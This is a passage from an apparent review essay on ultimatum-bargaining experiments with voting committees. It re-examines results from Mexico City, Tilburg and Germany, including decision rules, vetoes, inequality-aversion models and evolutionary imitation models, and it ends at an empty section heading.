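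The online proposers also fell well short of the most profitable offers. Santos and colleagues don't report acceptance rates, but one can estimate the chance that an offer would pass from their averages and standard deviations by assuming that responders' minimum acceptable offers follow a bell curve. This gives a most profitable offer in groups of five of about 20 percent of the pie when one acceptance is enough and 47 percent when all must accept. In groups of ten, the figures are about 16 and 54 percent. The most profitable offers under the two rules therefore differ by 27 points in groups of five and 38 points in groups of ten, while the average actual offers differed by 5 and 9 points. The estimates for groups in which all must accept are rough, because they depend on the few most demanding people, but the shortfall is too large to come from the shape of the curve alone.

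The stricter rule probably left responders with less, even though offers became more generous. In the earlier worked example, responders gained from such a rule only because the proposer raised the offer enough to offset the higher risk of rejection. The online proposers did not raise theirs enough. By the same rough estimate, about 70 percent of offers would fail in groups of ten when all nine responders had to accept, compared with about 5 percent when one acceptance was enough. Counting failed offers as zero, each responder would earn about 1.5 percent of the pie under the strict rule and 2.9 percent under the lenient one.

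On this reading, the online results fit much of what Messick and colleagues argued. Their first claim, that the rule has no effect, was too strong, but their broader claim, that proposers don't work out what the rule implies, also describes people who had passed a test of the rules. Such a test removes participants who don't know that all nine responders must accept, but it doesn't help the rest see that nine acceptances are much harder to get than one. Messick and colleagues likewise found that making the rule more obvious was not enough to bring offers to the most profitable level.

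Repetition seems to teach proposers more than explanation does. In the Zurich experiment, proposers came close to the most profitable offers without anyone teaching them the arithmetic, and Grosskopf's proposers learned that they could demand more from three responders than from one. But in both experiments an offer failed only if every responder rejected it, so the proposers were learning to offer less. Learning to offer more might be harder or easier. Proposers notice at once when they offer a committee too little, because they lose the whole pie, but an accepted offer doesn't show them how much less they could have offered.

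## Experiments with voting groups on both sides

Elbittar and colleagues put groups of three on both sides and did not let the members talk. They tested all three decision rules over repeated rounds, so their experiment can show whether proposers learn to raise their offers as well as lower them.

### The experiment in Mexico City

Elbittar and colleagues recruited undergraduates from introductory classes at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, a university in Mexico City, to avoid students who had taken courses such as game theory. Each session had 24 to 30 students, half of them proposers and half responders. They kept these roles for two practice rounds and ten rounds that could count for money.

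In the group sessions, the computer formed new groups of three before every round. Each of the three proposers entered an offer between 0 and 100 points, and the computer sent one of these offers at random. The three responders then voted on it. Afterwards, both groups learned whether the offer had passed and how many responders had voted for it.

Because the computer picked one proposer's offer at random, Elbittar and colleagues did not need a second voting rule for the proposers. A proposer's offer affects the round only if the computer picks it, and it then becomes the group's offer, so each proposer has a reason to write down the offer they would make alone.

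At the end, the computer randomly picked one of the ten rounds to pay out. Each student received 2.60 pesos, about 23 US cents, for every point their side had won in that round, plus 20 pesos for taking part. Two groups had about 68 dollars to divide. In a control version, one proposer and one responder had a third of that sum to divide. The data cover 170 responders, who cast 1,940 votes.

### How the responders voted

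Elbittar and colleagues tested whether people vote the same way on a committee as alone by comparing votes on offers of the same size in a logit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Committee members were slightly more inclined to reject than single responders under every rule, but none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The coefficients were 0.64 when all had to accept, 0.31 when one acceptance was enough and 0.27 under majority rule.

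One more point in the offer lowers the same scale by 0.23, so being on a committee where all had to accept had about the same effect as an offer 2.8 points lower. With the other two rules, the effect was like that of an offer a little over one point lower. The estimates are imprecise. For the committees where all had to accept, the data are compatible with members accepting 2 points less than single responders, wanting 8 points more, or anything in between. Elbittar and colleagues did not find a difference, but they could have missed one large enough to matter to a proposer.

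The rule did change the results of the votes. For the same offer, the odds of rejection were about 20 times higher for a group than for a single responder when all members had to accept (coefficient +2.98), and about 18 times lower when one acceptance was enough (−2.87). Committees deciding by majority did not differ significantly from single responders.

Elbittar and colleagues first ran these tests on the first round alone, as in the one-shot experiments of Messick and colleagues and of Bornstein and Yaniv. Neither the votes nor the group results differed significantly between rules. But the two can't both be the same across rules, because different rules turn the same voting behavior into different group results. They concluded that one round gave too little data and pooled all ten.

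Pooling makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In a session of 30 students, the same 15 responders make up all 50 committees, but the regression treats each committee as independent. Everyone in a session also sees some of the same offers and results, so the students influence each other. Strictly speaking, only the sessions are independent observations, and there were few for each rule.

The published counts allow a simpler check of whether members voted independently. One can put the share of votes to reject at each offer size into the formulas and compare the predicted number of failed offers with the actual number. When all members had to accept, the formulas predict about 46 failures in 150 offers, and 44 failed. Under majority rule, they predict about 26 in 170, and 31 failed. When one acceptance was enough, they predict 8 in 150, but the published table lists 23.

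### An impossible row

The mismatch comes mostly from offers of 45 to 49 points. When one acceptance was enough, the 2011 table lists 25 such offers, of which 9 failed, but only 3 individual votes to reject them. An offer fails under this rule only if all three responders reject it, so 3 votes can produce at most one failure. The overall failure rate of 15.3 percent is therefore too high, and correcting this row alone lowers it to at most 10 percent.

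The 2005 working paper helps to locate the error. At that point Elbittar and colleagues had run two sessions with this rule, and the table lists 17 offers of 45 to 49 points and no failures. The 2011 version adds a third session, which brought 8 more offers of this size and, supposedly, 9 more failures. Subtracting the older table from the newer one gives the whole third session:

| Size of offer | Offers | Votes to reject | Failures listed | Failures the votes would produce |
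|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 17 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 40–44 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 35–39 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 30–34 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Below 30 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 15 | 16 | 5 |

The same subtraction gives no contradictions for the rule that all must accept, so the problem seems confined to this one session. If the votes are right, 12 of the 150 offers (8 percent) failed.

The votes look odd, though. According to these figures, all three responders rejected each of the five lowest offers and accepted each of the other 45, whereas at least a third of the committees in the first two sessions were split. Perhaps the data file for the third session held the committee's decision in place of each member's vote. The copy of the article that Elbittar and colleagues posted in an online archive in December 2022 has the same figures.

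The main result for groups holds without the doubtful third session. In the 2005 analysis, without that session, the coefficient for this rule was −2.97, almost the same as in 2011. The result for individual votes is less secure. The next table leaves out the third session and gives the percentage of votes to reject at each offer size.

| Size of offer | Single responder | All must accept | Majority rule | One acceptance is enough (first two sessions) |
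|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–49 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 40–44 | 7 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| 35–39 | 21 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| 30–34 | 13 | 40 | 24 | 49 |
| 25–29 | 39 | 75 | 30 | 33 |
| Below 25 | 80 | 92 | 57 | 59 |

For offers between 30 and 44 points, responders voted to reject most often when one acceptance was enough for the group to accept, which is what one would expect if people enjoy casting protest votes. The pattern does not continue below 30 points, and because each responder voted in every round, a few stubborn ones could produce it by chance. The regression accounts for such individual differences and does not find a significant effect, even without the third session (*p* = 0.33). Still, the evidence that the decision rule does not affect individual votes is weakest for the one-acceptance rule, where one would most expect an effect.

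The two versions also differ in smaller ways. The 2011 article reports three sessions each for majority rule and for the one-on-one control, but the numbers of offers and votes fit only two of each, plus the two sessions in which students played both games. The working paper has wrong counts for the offers that proposers wrote under majority rule, which in every row are exactly three times the number of offers sent. The 2011 article corrects these counts, which raises the average from 38 to 40.

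### What the proposers offered

| Rule | Average offer | Best offer in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| All must accept | 44 | 43 |
| Single responder | 40 | 38 |
| Majority rule | 40 | 36 |
| One acceptance is enough | 38 | 31 |

The average offers follow the predicted order, except that majority rule and the single responder tie, but their range is 6 points, compared with 12 in the worked example. The range is narrower mainly because proposers offered 7 points more than they needed to when one acceptance was enough. When all had to accept, they offered about as much as they should have.

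The gap narrowed with experience. In the regression, proposers who needed only one acceptance offered about a point more than the control group in the first round. Their offers then fell by about 0.65 points a round relative to the control, and by the tenth round they were 4.6 points below it. In that round, the estimated offers were about 44 when all responders had to accept, 39 to a single responder and 34 when one acceptance was enough, a spread of 9 points. Elbittar and colleagues think the slow start may have been bad luck, because more offers than expected failed in the early rounds.

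The third session also raised the average offer under this rule, from 36 in the first two sessions to 38 in all three. The students in that session must have offered about 42 on average, more than the control group. If the program really did show them that 16 of their 50 offers had failed, they had good reason not to go lower. Without that session, the spread between the rules would be 8 points.

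Proposers who needed everyone's vote offered about 3.7 points more than the control group from the start, so they seem to have understood immediately that three possible vetoes are riskier than one. Their offers stayed level for ten rounds, although 29 percent of them failed. All 29 offers of 50 points or more passed, so an equal split always earned the proposer 50 points. Offers of 45 to 49, the most common choice, failed 16 percent of the time and earned the proposer about 44 points on average. Only a quarter of the offers that proposers wrote were for 50 or more.

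The effect of this rule is only just statistically significant, and it depends on which participants are included. Elbittar and colleagues left out three proposers who seem to have typed in the amount they wanted to keep instead of their offer, one of whom offered 100 points eight times in a row. With those three included, the effect of requiring everyone's acceptance is significant only at the 6 percent level, and the effect of requiring one acceptance becomes stronger. In the working paper, they also left out a student who had offered 1 point in six consecutive rounds and had probably taken a game theory class. The 2011 analysis includes that student, which seems right, since offering 1 point is a strategy rather than a misunderstanding.

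The article's text does not always match its regression. Elbittar and colleagues write that offers fell significantly over time, which was true in the 2005 estimates. In the 2011 table, the general decline is small and not significant, and offers clearly fall only when one acceptance is enough. They also give a *p*-value of 0.42 for majority rule, but the coefficient and its standard error imply about 0.07. The regression puts majority offers two to four points below the control, yet the plain averages are the same. The safest conclusion is that majority rule had little effect, as one would expect from the worked example.

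In Mexico City, proposers who knew that a majority would decide offered about the same as proposers facing one person. Bornstein and Yaniv guessed that their proposing groups offered less because they expected a majority decision, but this expectation probably explains little of the ten-point gap between groups and individuals. Discussion or joint responsibility is a likelier cause.

### Whether the strict rule helped the responders

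Elbittar and colleagues present their results as support for Schelling's conjecture that a side gains from being harder to satisfy. Proposers offered more to a committee in which every member had a veto, but whether the committee gained also depends on how many offers failed. We can roughly estimate this gain from the published averages by counting failed offers as zero.

| Rule | Offers that failed | Average points per responder | Average points per proposer |
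|---|---|---|---|
| All must accept | 29% | 33 | 38 |
| Majority rule | 18% | 35 | 47 |
| Single responder | 15% | 36 | 49 |
| One acceptance is enough (with 12 failures) | 8% | 37 | 55 |

Responders with a veto received higher offers than single responders but earned slightly less. The difference in earnings is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the gain in the worked example, where a responder earned 40 points under the strict rule and 35 alone. In that example, every proposer made the best offer, and only 7 percent of offers failed. Real proposers vary in what they offer, and an offer of 35 is rejected far more often under the strict rule than by a single responder. The higher average offer does not make up for these rejections. The veto mainly hurt the proposers, who earned about 11 points less than against one person.

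### Twenty-four proposers who played both games

Majority rule is the hardest case to test because the model predicts that cautious proposers will offer a committee somewhat less than they would offer a single responder, while bold proposers will offer somewhat more. Elbittar and colleagues therefore ran two sessions in which each student played ten rounds of each game, with the order reversed in the second session.

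For the 24 proposers who played both, they compared each person's average offers in the two games and fitted a straight line:

average offer to a majority committee = 21.3 + 0.52 × average offer to a single responder.

On this line, someone who offers one person 30 points would offer a committee 37, and someone who offers one person 50 would offer a committee 47. The slope is significantly above 0 and below 1. Elbittar and colleagues take this as confirmation that bold proposers become more careful with committees and careful ones become bolder.

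Regression to the mean would produce the same slope. A proposer's average over ten rounds depends partly on chance, such as whether an early low offer failed. People with unusually high averages in one game will therefore tend to be less extreme in the other, even if the two games are identical. If the averages were equally spread out in both games, swapping the two sides of the equation would again give a slope of 0.52. That would seem to show that people who are bold with committees become careful with individuals, the opposite of the prediction.

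The model, unlike regression to the mean, predicts that offers to majority committees will be less spread out than offers to individuals. Across all the students, the standard deviation of offers was 13 points for majority committees and 12 for single responders. This comparison is crude because it mixes different people and includes the confused proposers, but it shows no sign of narrowing. A better control would have been a third session in which students played the one-on-one game twice.

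The line also crosses in the wrong place. It predicts that proposers who offer a single responder about 44 points will offer the committee the same amount, and that those who offer less will offer the committee more. In the model, the two offers are equal at the amount a single responder would reject one time in four, which is about 32 points on the estimated rejection curve. Between 32 and 44 points, where about half of all offers to single responders lay, the model predicts a lower offer to the committee and the line predicts a higher one. Elbittar and colleagues could answer that proposers act on the risk they believe they face, and that someone who offers 40 may overestimate the risk of rejection. But they did not measure those beliefs, and without them almost any crossing point would fit the model.

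In these sessions, responders who had played ten rounds alone were significantly less likely to vote to reject when they joined committees, an effect equivalent to about 8 points. In the 2005 analysis, the significant effect was for those who had played in the opposite order. Neither estimate is reliable, since each rests on about a dozen people, but the article's statement that experience made no difference doesn't fit its own table.

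### What the ban on talk buys and costs

The responders' results are easy to interpret because the experimenters kept the voters apart. They also recorded every vote, so they could test whether the decision rule changed how individuals voted or only how their votes were combined. Outside the faulty session, the votes closely matched the failed offers, which is good evidence that groups voting without discussion behave much as the formulas assume.

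Comparisons with the one-on-one control game are harder to interpret because the games differ in more than the voting rule. A group proposer's offer affects two other people's money, while a one-on-one proposer decides only for themselves. The group proposer's offer also has a one-in-thirty chance of determining the payment, because the computer draws one of three offers and one of ten rounds, compared with one in ten in the one-on-one game. The three group versions don't differ in these ways, so the six-point gap between the strictest and most lenient rules is better evidence about voting rules than the gap between either of them and the control.

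Elbittar and colleagues looked for an effect of the rule on individual votes where they were least likely to find one. They limit their conclusion to groups whose members have nothing in common except the outcome. In the working paper, they cite a review by Wildschut and colleagues of about 130 studies, which found that groups were more competitive than individuals, especially when the members had to reach one joint decision. Strangers who vote separately are the least likely to behave that way. They also mention a trust game experiment by Song in which the way a group made its decision did affect how people played.

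Proposers also received unusually good information. After each round, they saw how many of the three responders had accepted, so they could distinguish an offer that passed by one vote from one that passed by three. Committees that vote in private do not reveal this, so proposers facing them might learn more slowly.

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the design. An economics index lists a few later works that cite Elbittar and colleagues, but judging by their titles, these are reviews, theoretical papers and experiments with other games.

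The nearest successor is *Are Teams Less Inequality Averse than Individuals?* (He and Villeval, 2014). Students in China divided 400 points, some first as individuals and others first as teams of three, and teams played both proposer and responder. Members could not discuss freely. Each entered a proposal, and the team voted repeatedly, under a time limit, until all three agreed. He and Villeval derived aversion to being worse off than the other side from the smallest offer a team or individual would accept, and found no difference between teams and individuals. Teams whose members started further apart needed more rounds of voting, and it made no difference whether members could see who had made which proposal.

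He and Villeval's unanimity rule worked differently from the one in Mexico City, where one vote against an offer was enough to reject it. In the Chinese teams, a member who disagreed forced another vote, and the team ended up with a single minimum that all three had agreed on. Since He and Villeval used only this rule, their experiment can't show whether proposers respond to a change of rule. It does suggest that requiring unanimity without open discussion doesn't make responders more accommodating, whereas Bornstein and Yaniv had concluded that groups that talk are more accommodating.

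*Effects of a Management–Labor Context and Team Play on Ultimatum Game Outcomes* (Arkes, Kagel and Mezhvinsky, 2017) includes two-person teams, but its conditions differed in the stakes and in whether the two sides were called "management" and "labor". These labels made individuals offer a smaller share when the stakes were high. They had no significant effect on teams' offers, though teams accepted less often at higher stakes.

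Sauermann (2014) compared individuals, groups deciding by majority and groups deciding unanimously in one experiment. The game was a social dilemma, like the prisoner's dilemma, so no group had an offer to accept or reject.

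## Committees that decide on behalf of others

The responders in Mexico City voted only on money that they themselves would receive. Many real committees also decide for people who have no vote. A union's bargaining committee, for example, may accept a wage offer on behalf of occupations that have no seat on it. Experimenters have studied how much a proposer gives to people who can't reject an offer, and whether responders who can reject it will do so on those people's behalf.

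### One responder and one person without a vote

Güth and van Damme ran the simplest version with 216 students in Tilburg (*Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, 1993; journal version 1998). A proposer divided 120 points among three people: the proposer, a responder, and a third person who had no say. If the responder rejected the division, all three got nothing.

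When the responder could see the whole division, experienced proposers kept about 70 points, gave the responder about 40 and gave the third person about 10. When Güth and van Damme showed responders only their own share, proposers kept more and cut the third person's share to nearly 5 points, the minimum. When responders saw only the third person's share, proposers gave that person more than they gave the responder. Proposers seem to have been generous mainly when the responder could see it.

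Responders did very little for the third person. Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, cite Güth and van Damme's conclusion that they could not attribute any rejection to the third person's low share. Responders rejected more often when they could see only that share, but they rejected offers with high shares as well as low ones. Güth and van Damme think responders used the share to guess how much the proposer had left for them.

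### A committee drawn from two groups

In the game with six recipients and 100 euros, Feicht and colleagues replaced the single responder with a committee of three. They call the group with more seats the strong group and the other the weak group. The strong group held either two or all three seats, and accepting an offer required either a majority or all three votes. When the weak group had a seat, both groups had a veto under the unanimity rule, but the two strong members could outvote the weak one under majority rule.

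Each of the four combinations had 16 games, and each participant played only once. Proposers and committee members knew the decision rule and who sat on the committee. The table lists average offers in euros. The numbers of accepted offers under majority rule were calculated from the published averages.

| Groups on the committee | Rule | Proposer's share | Each strong member | Each weak member | Offers accepted |
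|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | All must accept | 34.9 | 16.3 | 5.4 | 10 of 16 |
| Strong only | Majority | 35.5 | 16.4 | 5.1 | 14 of 16 |
| Both | All must accept | 27.1 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 16 of 16 |
| Both | Majority | 33.8 | 14.0 | 8.1 | 13 of 16 |

With only the strong group on the committee, the decision rule made almost no difference to offers. Proposers in Mexico City had offered about four points more when all had to accept than under majority rule, but Feicht and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size, because proposers' claims varied so much that the difference between two sets of 16 games has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

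The same rule mattered much more when it gave the weak group a veto. No proposer then offered its members less than 9 euros each, while the most common offer to members of an unrepresented group was nothing. Giving the weak group a seat on a committee where everyone had to accept raised its total from about 16 euros to 36. About 11 of the extra euros came from the strong group and 8 from the proposer.

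A seat without a veto may have helped weak members too. Under majority rule, proposers offered them 8.1 euros each if the weak group had a seat and 5.1 if it didn't (*p* = 0.064). The drop in the proposer's own share when both groups had a veto is also only borderline significant (*p* = 0.054 and 0.088 compared with the two kinds of strong-only committee).

### Inequality aversion

Feicht and colleagues explain these offers with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It describes people who dislike inequality, and who dislike being behind others more than being ahead. For person *i* in a game with *n* players, a division is worth

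*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ × (total amount by which others are ahead of *i*)/(*n* − 1) − βᵢ × (total amount by which *i* is ahead of others)/(*n* − 1),

where *x*ᵢ is the person's own payoff, α measures the dislike of being behind, and β the dislike of being ahead. A rejection leaves everyone with nothing, which is worth 0, so a responder accepts any division worth more than that.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. In a two-person game over 100 points, someone with that α would accept offers of about 24 points or more, close to the average minimum acceptable offer of 27.

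Under the formula, the same division is worth much more to strong members than to weak ones. Suppose the proposer keeps 34 euros and gives each of the three strong members 17 and each of the three weak members 5. A strong member is 17 euros behind the proposer and 12 ahead of each weak member, so the division is worth 17 − 17α/6 − 36β/6, or about 13.7 euros with the average values of α and β. A weak member is 29 euros behind the proposer and 12 behind each strong member, so the division is worth 5 − 65α/6, which is just below zero with the average α, and an average weak member would reject it.

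### The critical responder

The proposer doesn't know how strongly each committee member dislikes inequality. Feicht and colleagues assume that α varies from person to person and that β is a fixed fraction of it. The offer then depends on the critical responder. On a committee of only strong members, this is the most inequality-averse member if all must accept and the middle one under majority rule. If both groups have a veto, the proposer has to satisfy both the more averse of the two strong members and the weak member.

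Suppose a division gives the weak group nothing and 80 percent of strong members would accept it. If members vote independently, a committee of three strong members would pass it 90 percent of the time under majority rule and 51 percent of the time if all must accept. If the weak group has one of the three seats, its member votes against, so both strong members have to accept for the division to pass under majority rule, which happens 64 percent of the time. If all must accept, it never passes.

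The model therefore predicts that proposers claim least when both groups have a veto, and that they then offer strong members only slightly more than weak ones. Both predictions held, and strong members received 12.4 euros each and weak members 11.9. The model also predicted the order of rejections correctly. It predicts that, when the proposer ignores a weak group without a veto, claims are lower if a strong-only committee must agree unanimously than under majority rule, but claims were practically the same in both cases.

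### Why the model would leave the unrepresented with nothing

A proposer gains from sharing with an unrepresented group only if doing so makes the committee more willing to accept. Suppose the proposer takes one euro from each strong member and gives one to each weak member. A strong member's utility falls by 1 from the lost euro and by α/6 from being one euro further behind the proposer. It rises by β because the strong member's lead over each of the three weak members shrinks by two euros. The change makes the strong member more willing to accept only if β is greater than 1 + α/6.

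Feicht and colleagues express the same condition in terms of α, which has to be at least 3 if β is half as large. They call this a rather high value. It would also put β at 1.5 or more, which Fehr and Schmidt's model does not allow, because it assumes that β is never above 1. Someone with a higher β would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead over others.

The model therefore predicts that members of an unrepresented group get nothing. Many did, but the average offer was about 5 euros. The proposer's dislike of inequality can't explain those 5 euros. In the formula, a proposer who is ahead of everyone cares only about the total gap, which stays the same however the proposer divides the rest between the groups. Some proposers probably thought it wrong to leave three people with nothing.

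Kagel and Wolfe found a more basic problem with the inequality-aversion model. In their game, a proposer divided 15 dollars among three people, and the experimenters then picked one of the two recipients at random to respond. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the other recipient got a consolation prize of between 0 and 12 dollars, depending on the session. When the prize was 12 dollars, rejecting an offer left the responder 12 dollars behind the other recipient, usually a bigger gap than accepting would have left. Inequality-averse responders should therefore have accepted nearly every offer, but the actual responders rejected 22 percent, compared with 21 percent when there was no prize.

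In another session, the third person lost 10 dollars after a rejection, and responders still rejected about as often as before, allowing for the size of the offers. Kagel and Wolfe's responders seem to have compared themselves with the proposer and mostly ignored the third person. They may also have been punishing the proposer's intention to divide the money unfairly. van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) note in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* that people are more likely to accept a nine-to-one division if chance produced it, although the payoffs are the same.

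### The strictest rule produced the most rejections and the fewest

When all three members had to accept, strong-only committees rejected six of 16 offers, and committees with members from both groups rejected none. In both cases a single vote could reject an offer, so the difference must come from the offers or from who was voting.

Proposers facing a strong-only committee disagreed widely about how to treat the weak group, and so did the responders. Of the six rejected offers, two let the proposer keep more than half the pie and three gave the weak group nothing, with one offer doing both. In the other two, the proposer claimed a modest share and treated the groups equally. Feicht and colleagues call this disagreement "normative uncertainty". Because each of the three members has a veto, an offer has to satisfy every member's idea of what is appropriate, and there may be no offer that does.

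Giving a weak member a veto removes much of this uncertainty. The proposer can no longer consider giving the weak group nothing, so an almost equal division becomes the obvious choice. Because the proposer has to use whole euros, the most equal division possible is 16 for the proposer and 14 for each of the others. Offers to weak members had a standard deviation of 2 euros when both groups had a veto, compared with 5.5 when a strong-only committee had to agree unanimously.

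A simpler possible explanation is that responders had less to object to, because proposers claimed about 8 euros less when both groups had a veto. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but not for the two rejected offers that treated the groups equally. Rejecting those offers cost each responder more than 10 euros. Since the proposer kept so little, they would have rejected because of inequality only if their α were nearly 3, about six times the average.

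They may have objected to the weak group getting as much as it did. Riedl and Výrašteková (2002), in *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments*, found similar objections in a game with two responders, who each had a veto and said in advance which divisions they would accept. About half of the responders cared only about their own share. The rest also considered the other responder's share, and some rejected offers that gave that person too little, while others rejected offers that gave that person too much.

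The individual votes provide no evidence that strong members protected the weak group. For a given claim by the proposer, a larger share for the weak group left less for strong members, who became less likely to accept the proposal, as one would expect from self-interested people. Weak members became more likely to accept as their share rose. Women in both groups accepted more often than men.

Some of the published significance tests overstate the evidence on rejections. Two of the chi-squared statistics are exactly twice what 16 games per treatment would give, as if each game had been counted twice. An exact test on the actual number of games still finds a significant difference between six rejections and none (*p* = 0.02). But the difference between none and three, when both groups had seats and only the rule changed, could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23), although Feicht and colleagues report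 it as significant at the 1 percent level. The same is true of the difference between six and two on strong-only committees (*p* = 0.22). The experiment provides reasonable evidence that who sits on a unanimous committee affects how often offers are rejected, but weak evidence that the rule does.

If the difference between six and two rejections is real, the strong group was worse off when each of its three members had a veto. Counting rejected offers as zero, its members averaged 10.6 euros when all had to accept and 15.1 euros under majority rule. Members of the unrepresented group, who had no say in the rejections, averaged 3.4 euros when all had to accept and 4.4 euros under majority rule.

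### Five minutes of chat before the offer

In the experiments on joint decisions, members of one side talked among themselves. Feicht and colleagues ran a second set of games in which the proposer and the committee could chat online for five minutes before the offer. The three recipients without a vote were not in the chat, and the messages were not binding.

The researchers expected the chat to reduce rejections only because it could reveal how responders think others should be treated. Responders have less reason to lie about that than about how much they need for themselves. They gain by exaggerating their own needs, so a proposer has little reason to believe those claims. In interviews for a related project, German union and employer representatives described informal "non-talks" that similarly let each side know what the other could never accept.

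The effect was larger than one would expect from this argument. With the chat, none of the 34 offers failed, compared with 11 of 64 without it, and proposers claimed much less. The table shows the average offers in euros, with the change from the games without a chat in brackets.

| Groups on the committee | Rule | Games | Proposer's share | Each strong member | Each weak member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
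| Strong only | All must accept | 9 | 22.3 (−12.6) | 19.7 (+3.4) | 6.2 (+0.8) |
| Strong only | Majority | 8 | 24.3 (−11.3) | 19.0 (+2.6) | 6.3 (+1.2) |
| Both | All must accept | 9 | 16.0 (−11.1) | 14.0 (+1.6) | 14.0 (+2.1) |
| Both | Majority | 8 | 19.4 (−14.4) | 15.8 (+1.8) | 11.1 (+3.1) |

When both groups had a veto, all nine proposers offered exactly 14 euros to everyone else. Most of the money that proposers gave up went to groups represented in the chat, including weak groups without a veto. Offers to unrepresented groups barely rose.

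The comparison has a serious weakness because Feicht and colleagues ran the games without a chat in Nuremberg in February 2013 and the games with one in Düsseldorf in May 2014. Differences between the two groups of students could therefore explain part of the gap. They also ran only eight or nine games of each kind. Still, claims fell by more than 10 points in all four treatments, and in the chat logs participants agreed on the divisions that proposers then offered, so the chat probably had a large effect of its own. The journal version, *On the impact of quotas and decision rules in collective bargaining* (Feicht, Grimm and colleagues, 2017), also reports that the chat substantially reduced rejections and proposers' shares.

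Judging by the logs, the chat seems to have influenced decisions as well as revealed what people thought was fair. When both groups had a veto, the proposer suggested the most equal division in seven of nine conversations. When a strong-only committee had to agree unanimously, the proposer did so in one of nine and suggested an unequal division in seven. In one of these conversations, a responder pointed out that the other group had no vote and couldn't see what they were doing, and asked for 25 euros for each strong member and nothing for the others. The proposer asked, "Shall I really punish the receivers in such a way?" but agreed after another responder threatened to reject anything else. In a conversation under majority rule, a responder said "Life is hard" in answer to similar doubts.

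Weak members who had a seat but no veto also sometimes had to give way. In one conversation, the weak member asked for an equal division, but the two strong members bargained their own shares up to 18 euros. One of them remarked that 7 euros plus the payment for taking part was still enough for the weak group.

Such talks raised the earnings of unrepresented people, because no offers failed after a chat, although Feicht and colleagues conclude that these people do not benefit at all. The offers to them hardly improved. When all committee members had to accept, members of an unrepresented group earned an average of 6.2 euros with a chat and 3.4 without one. Under majority rule, they earned 6.3 euros with a chat and 4.4 without one. They still received less than a third as much as the strong members who had talked to the proposer.

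## Evolutionary models of a required number of acceptances

People came to all of these experiments with some idea of a fair offer, and the decision rule affected how they acted on it. Evolutionary models leave that idea out. They simulate players who each have an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, and players who earn little tend to copy those who earn more. The modeller changes the decision rule and observes which offers spread. This can show whether a strict rule favours generous offers among players who have no sense of fairness and never calculate a probability, which is useful because proposers in the committee experiments were poor at such calculations. The models can't show what a particular person will offer.

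### Payoffs, copying and exploration

Most models of this game come from one group of researchers in Portugal. The models express offers and minimums as fractions of the pie. The payoffs are the same as in the online experiment. If at least *M* of the *N* − 1 responders accept an offer *p*, the proposer keeps 1 − *p* and each responder gets *p*/(*N* − 1). Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

In *Structural power and the evolution of collective fairness in social networks* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2017), every member of a group proposes once and responds *N* − 1 times. A player's offer affects only what they earn as a proposer, so a selfish player does best by making the smallest offer that will pass while everyone else offers generously.

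If all members make the same offer and every offer passes, each earns 1, whatever the offer. With ten players and offers of 10 percent, for example, a player earns 0.9 as proposer and nine payments of 0.011 as responder. A population of stingy players who accept everything earns as much as a population of generous ones. Total earnings fall only when offers fail. In these models, "fairer" means more equal within each game.

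Players change their strategies by imitation. The program picks two players at random, and the first copies the second with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(*f*₂ − *f*₁))),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their earnings and β is the strength of selection. If they earn the same, the probability is one half. If β is 1, a player copies someone who earns 0.5 more 62 percent of the time, and someone who earns 0.5 less 38 percent of the time. If β is 10, those figures become 99.3 and 0.7 percent. Imitation can also go wrong. In the 2017 simulations, each copied number shifted at random by up to 5 percentage points. And now and then a player ignores everyone else and picks a strategy at random, which modellers call exploration.

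### The first model

*Evolutionary dynamics of group fairness* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the multiplayer ultimatum game and studied it with equations and simulations. It found that requiring more acceptances raises offers considerably.

The equations describe replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population's average become more common. A strategy's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *f* is the strategy's earnings and *f̄* is the average. The population is infinitely large and nobody makes mistakes, so the starting mixture of strategies determines the outcome. The set of starting mixtures that lead to a particular outcome is that outcome's basin of attraction.

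Santos, Santos and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Fairness in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games*, illustrate this with groups of five and only three strategies. Some players offer half of the pie and reject anything less, some offer a tenth and accept a tenth, and some offer half but accept a tenth. The set of starting populations that evolve toward high offers is larger when all four responders must accept than when one acceptance is enough.

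A proposer keeps 0.9 of the pie from a low offer and 0.5 from a high one, so the low offer earns more only if the group accepts it more than five-ninths of the time. If all four responders must accept, the low offer earns less once more than about 14 percent of players reject low offers. If one acceptance is enough, that threshold rises to about 82 percent.

In the simulations, the effect of group size depended on the rule, as the formulas for voting committees would suggest.

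The 2015 simulations also produced fairer offers when players sometimes copied others wrongly or misjudged how well they were doing. Errors in copying a minimum acceptable offer of zero can only raise it, so they keep some demanding responders in the population, and proposers who offer almost nothing sometimes lose the pie when these responders reject the offer. Santos and colleagues report that more exploration has a similar effect.

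Errors don't help in every model, though. *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2012) reaches the opposite conclusion for the two-person game in a spatially structured population. The standard argument is that people who reject low offers die out because they earn less than people who accept anything. *Altruistic behavior pays*, which also models two players, shows that random fluctuations keep them in the population under some dynamics.

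### Agents that learn from their own earnings

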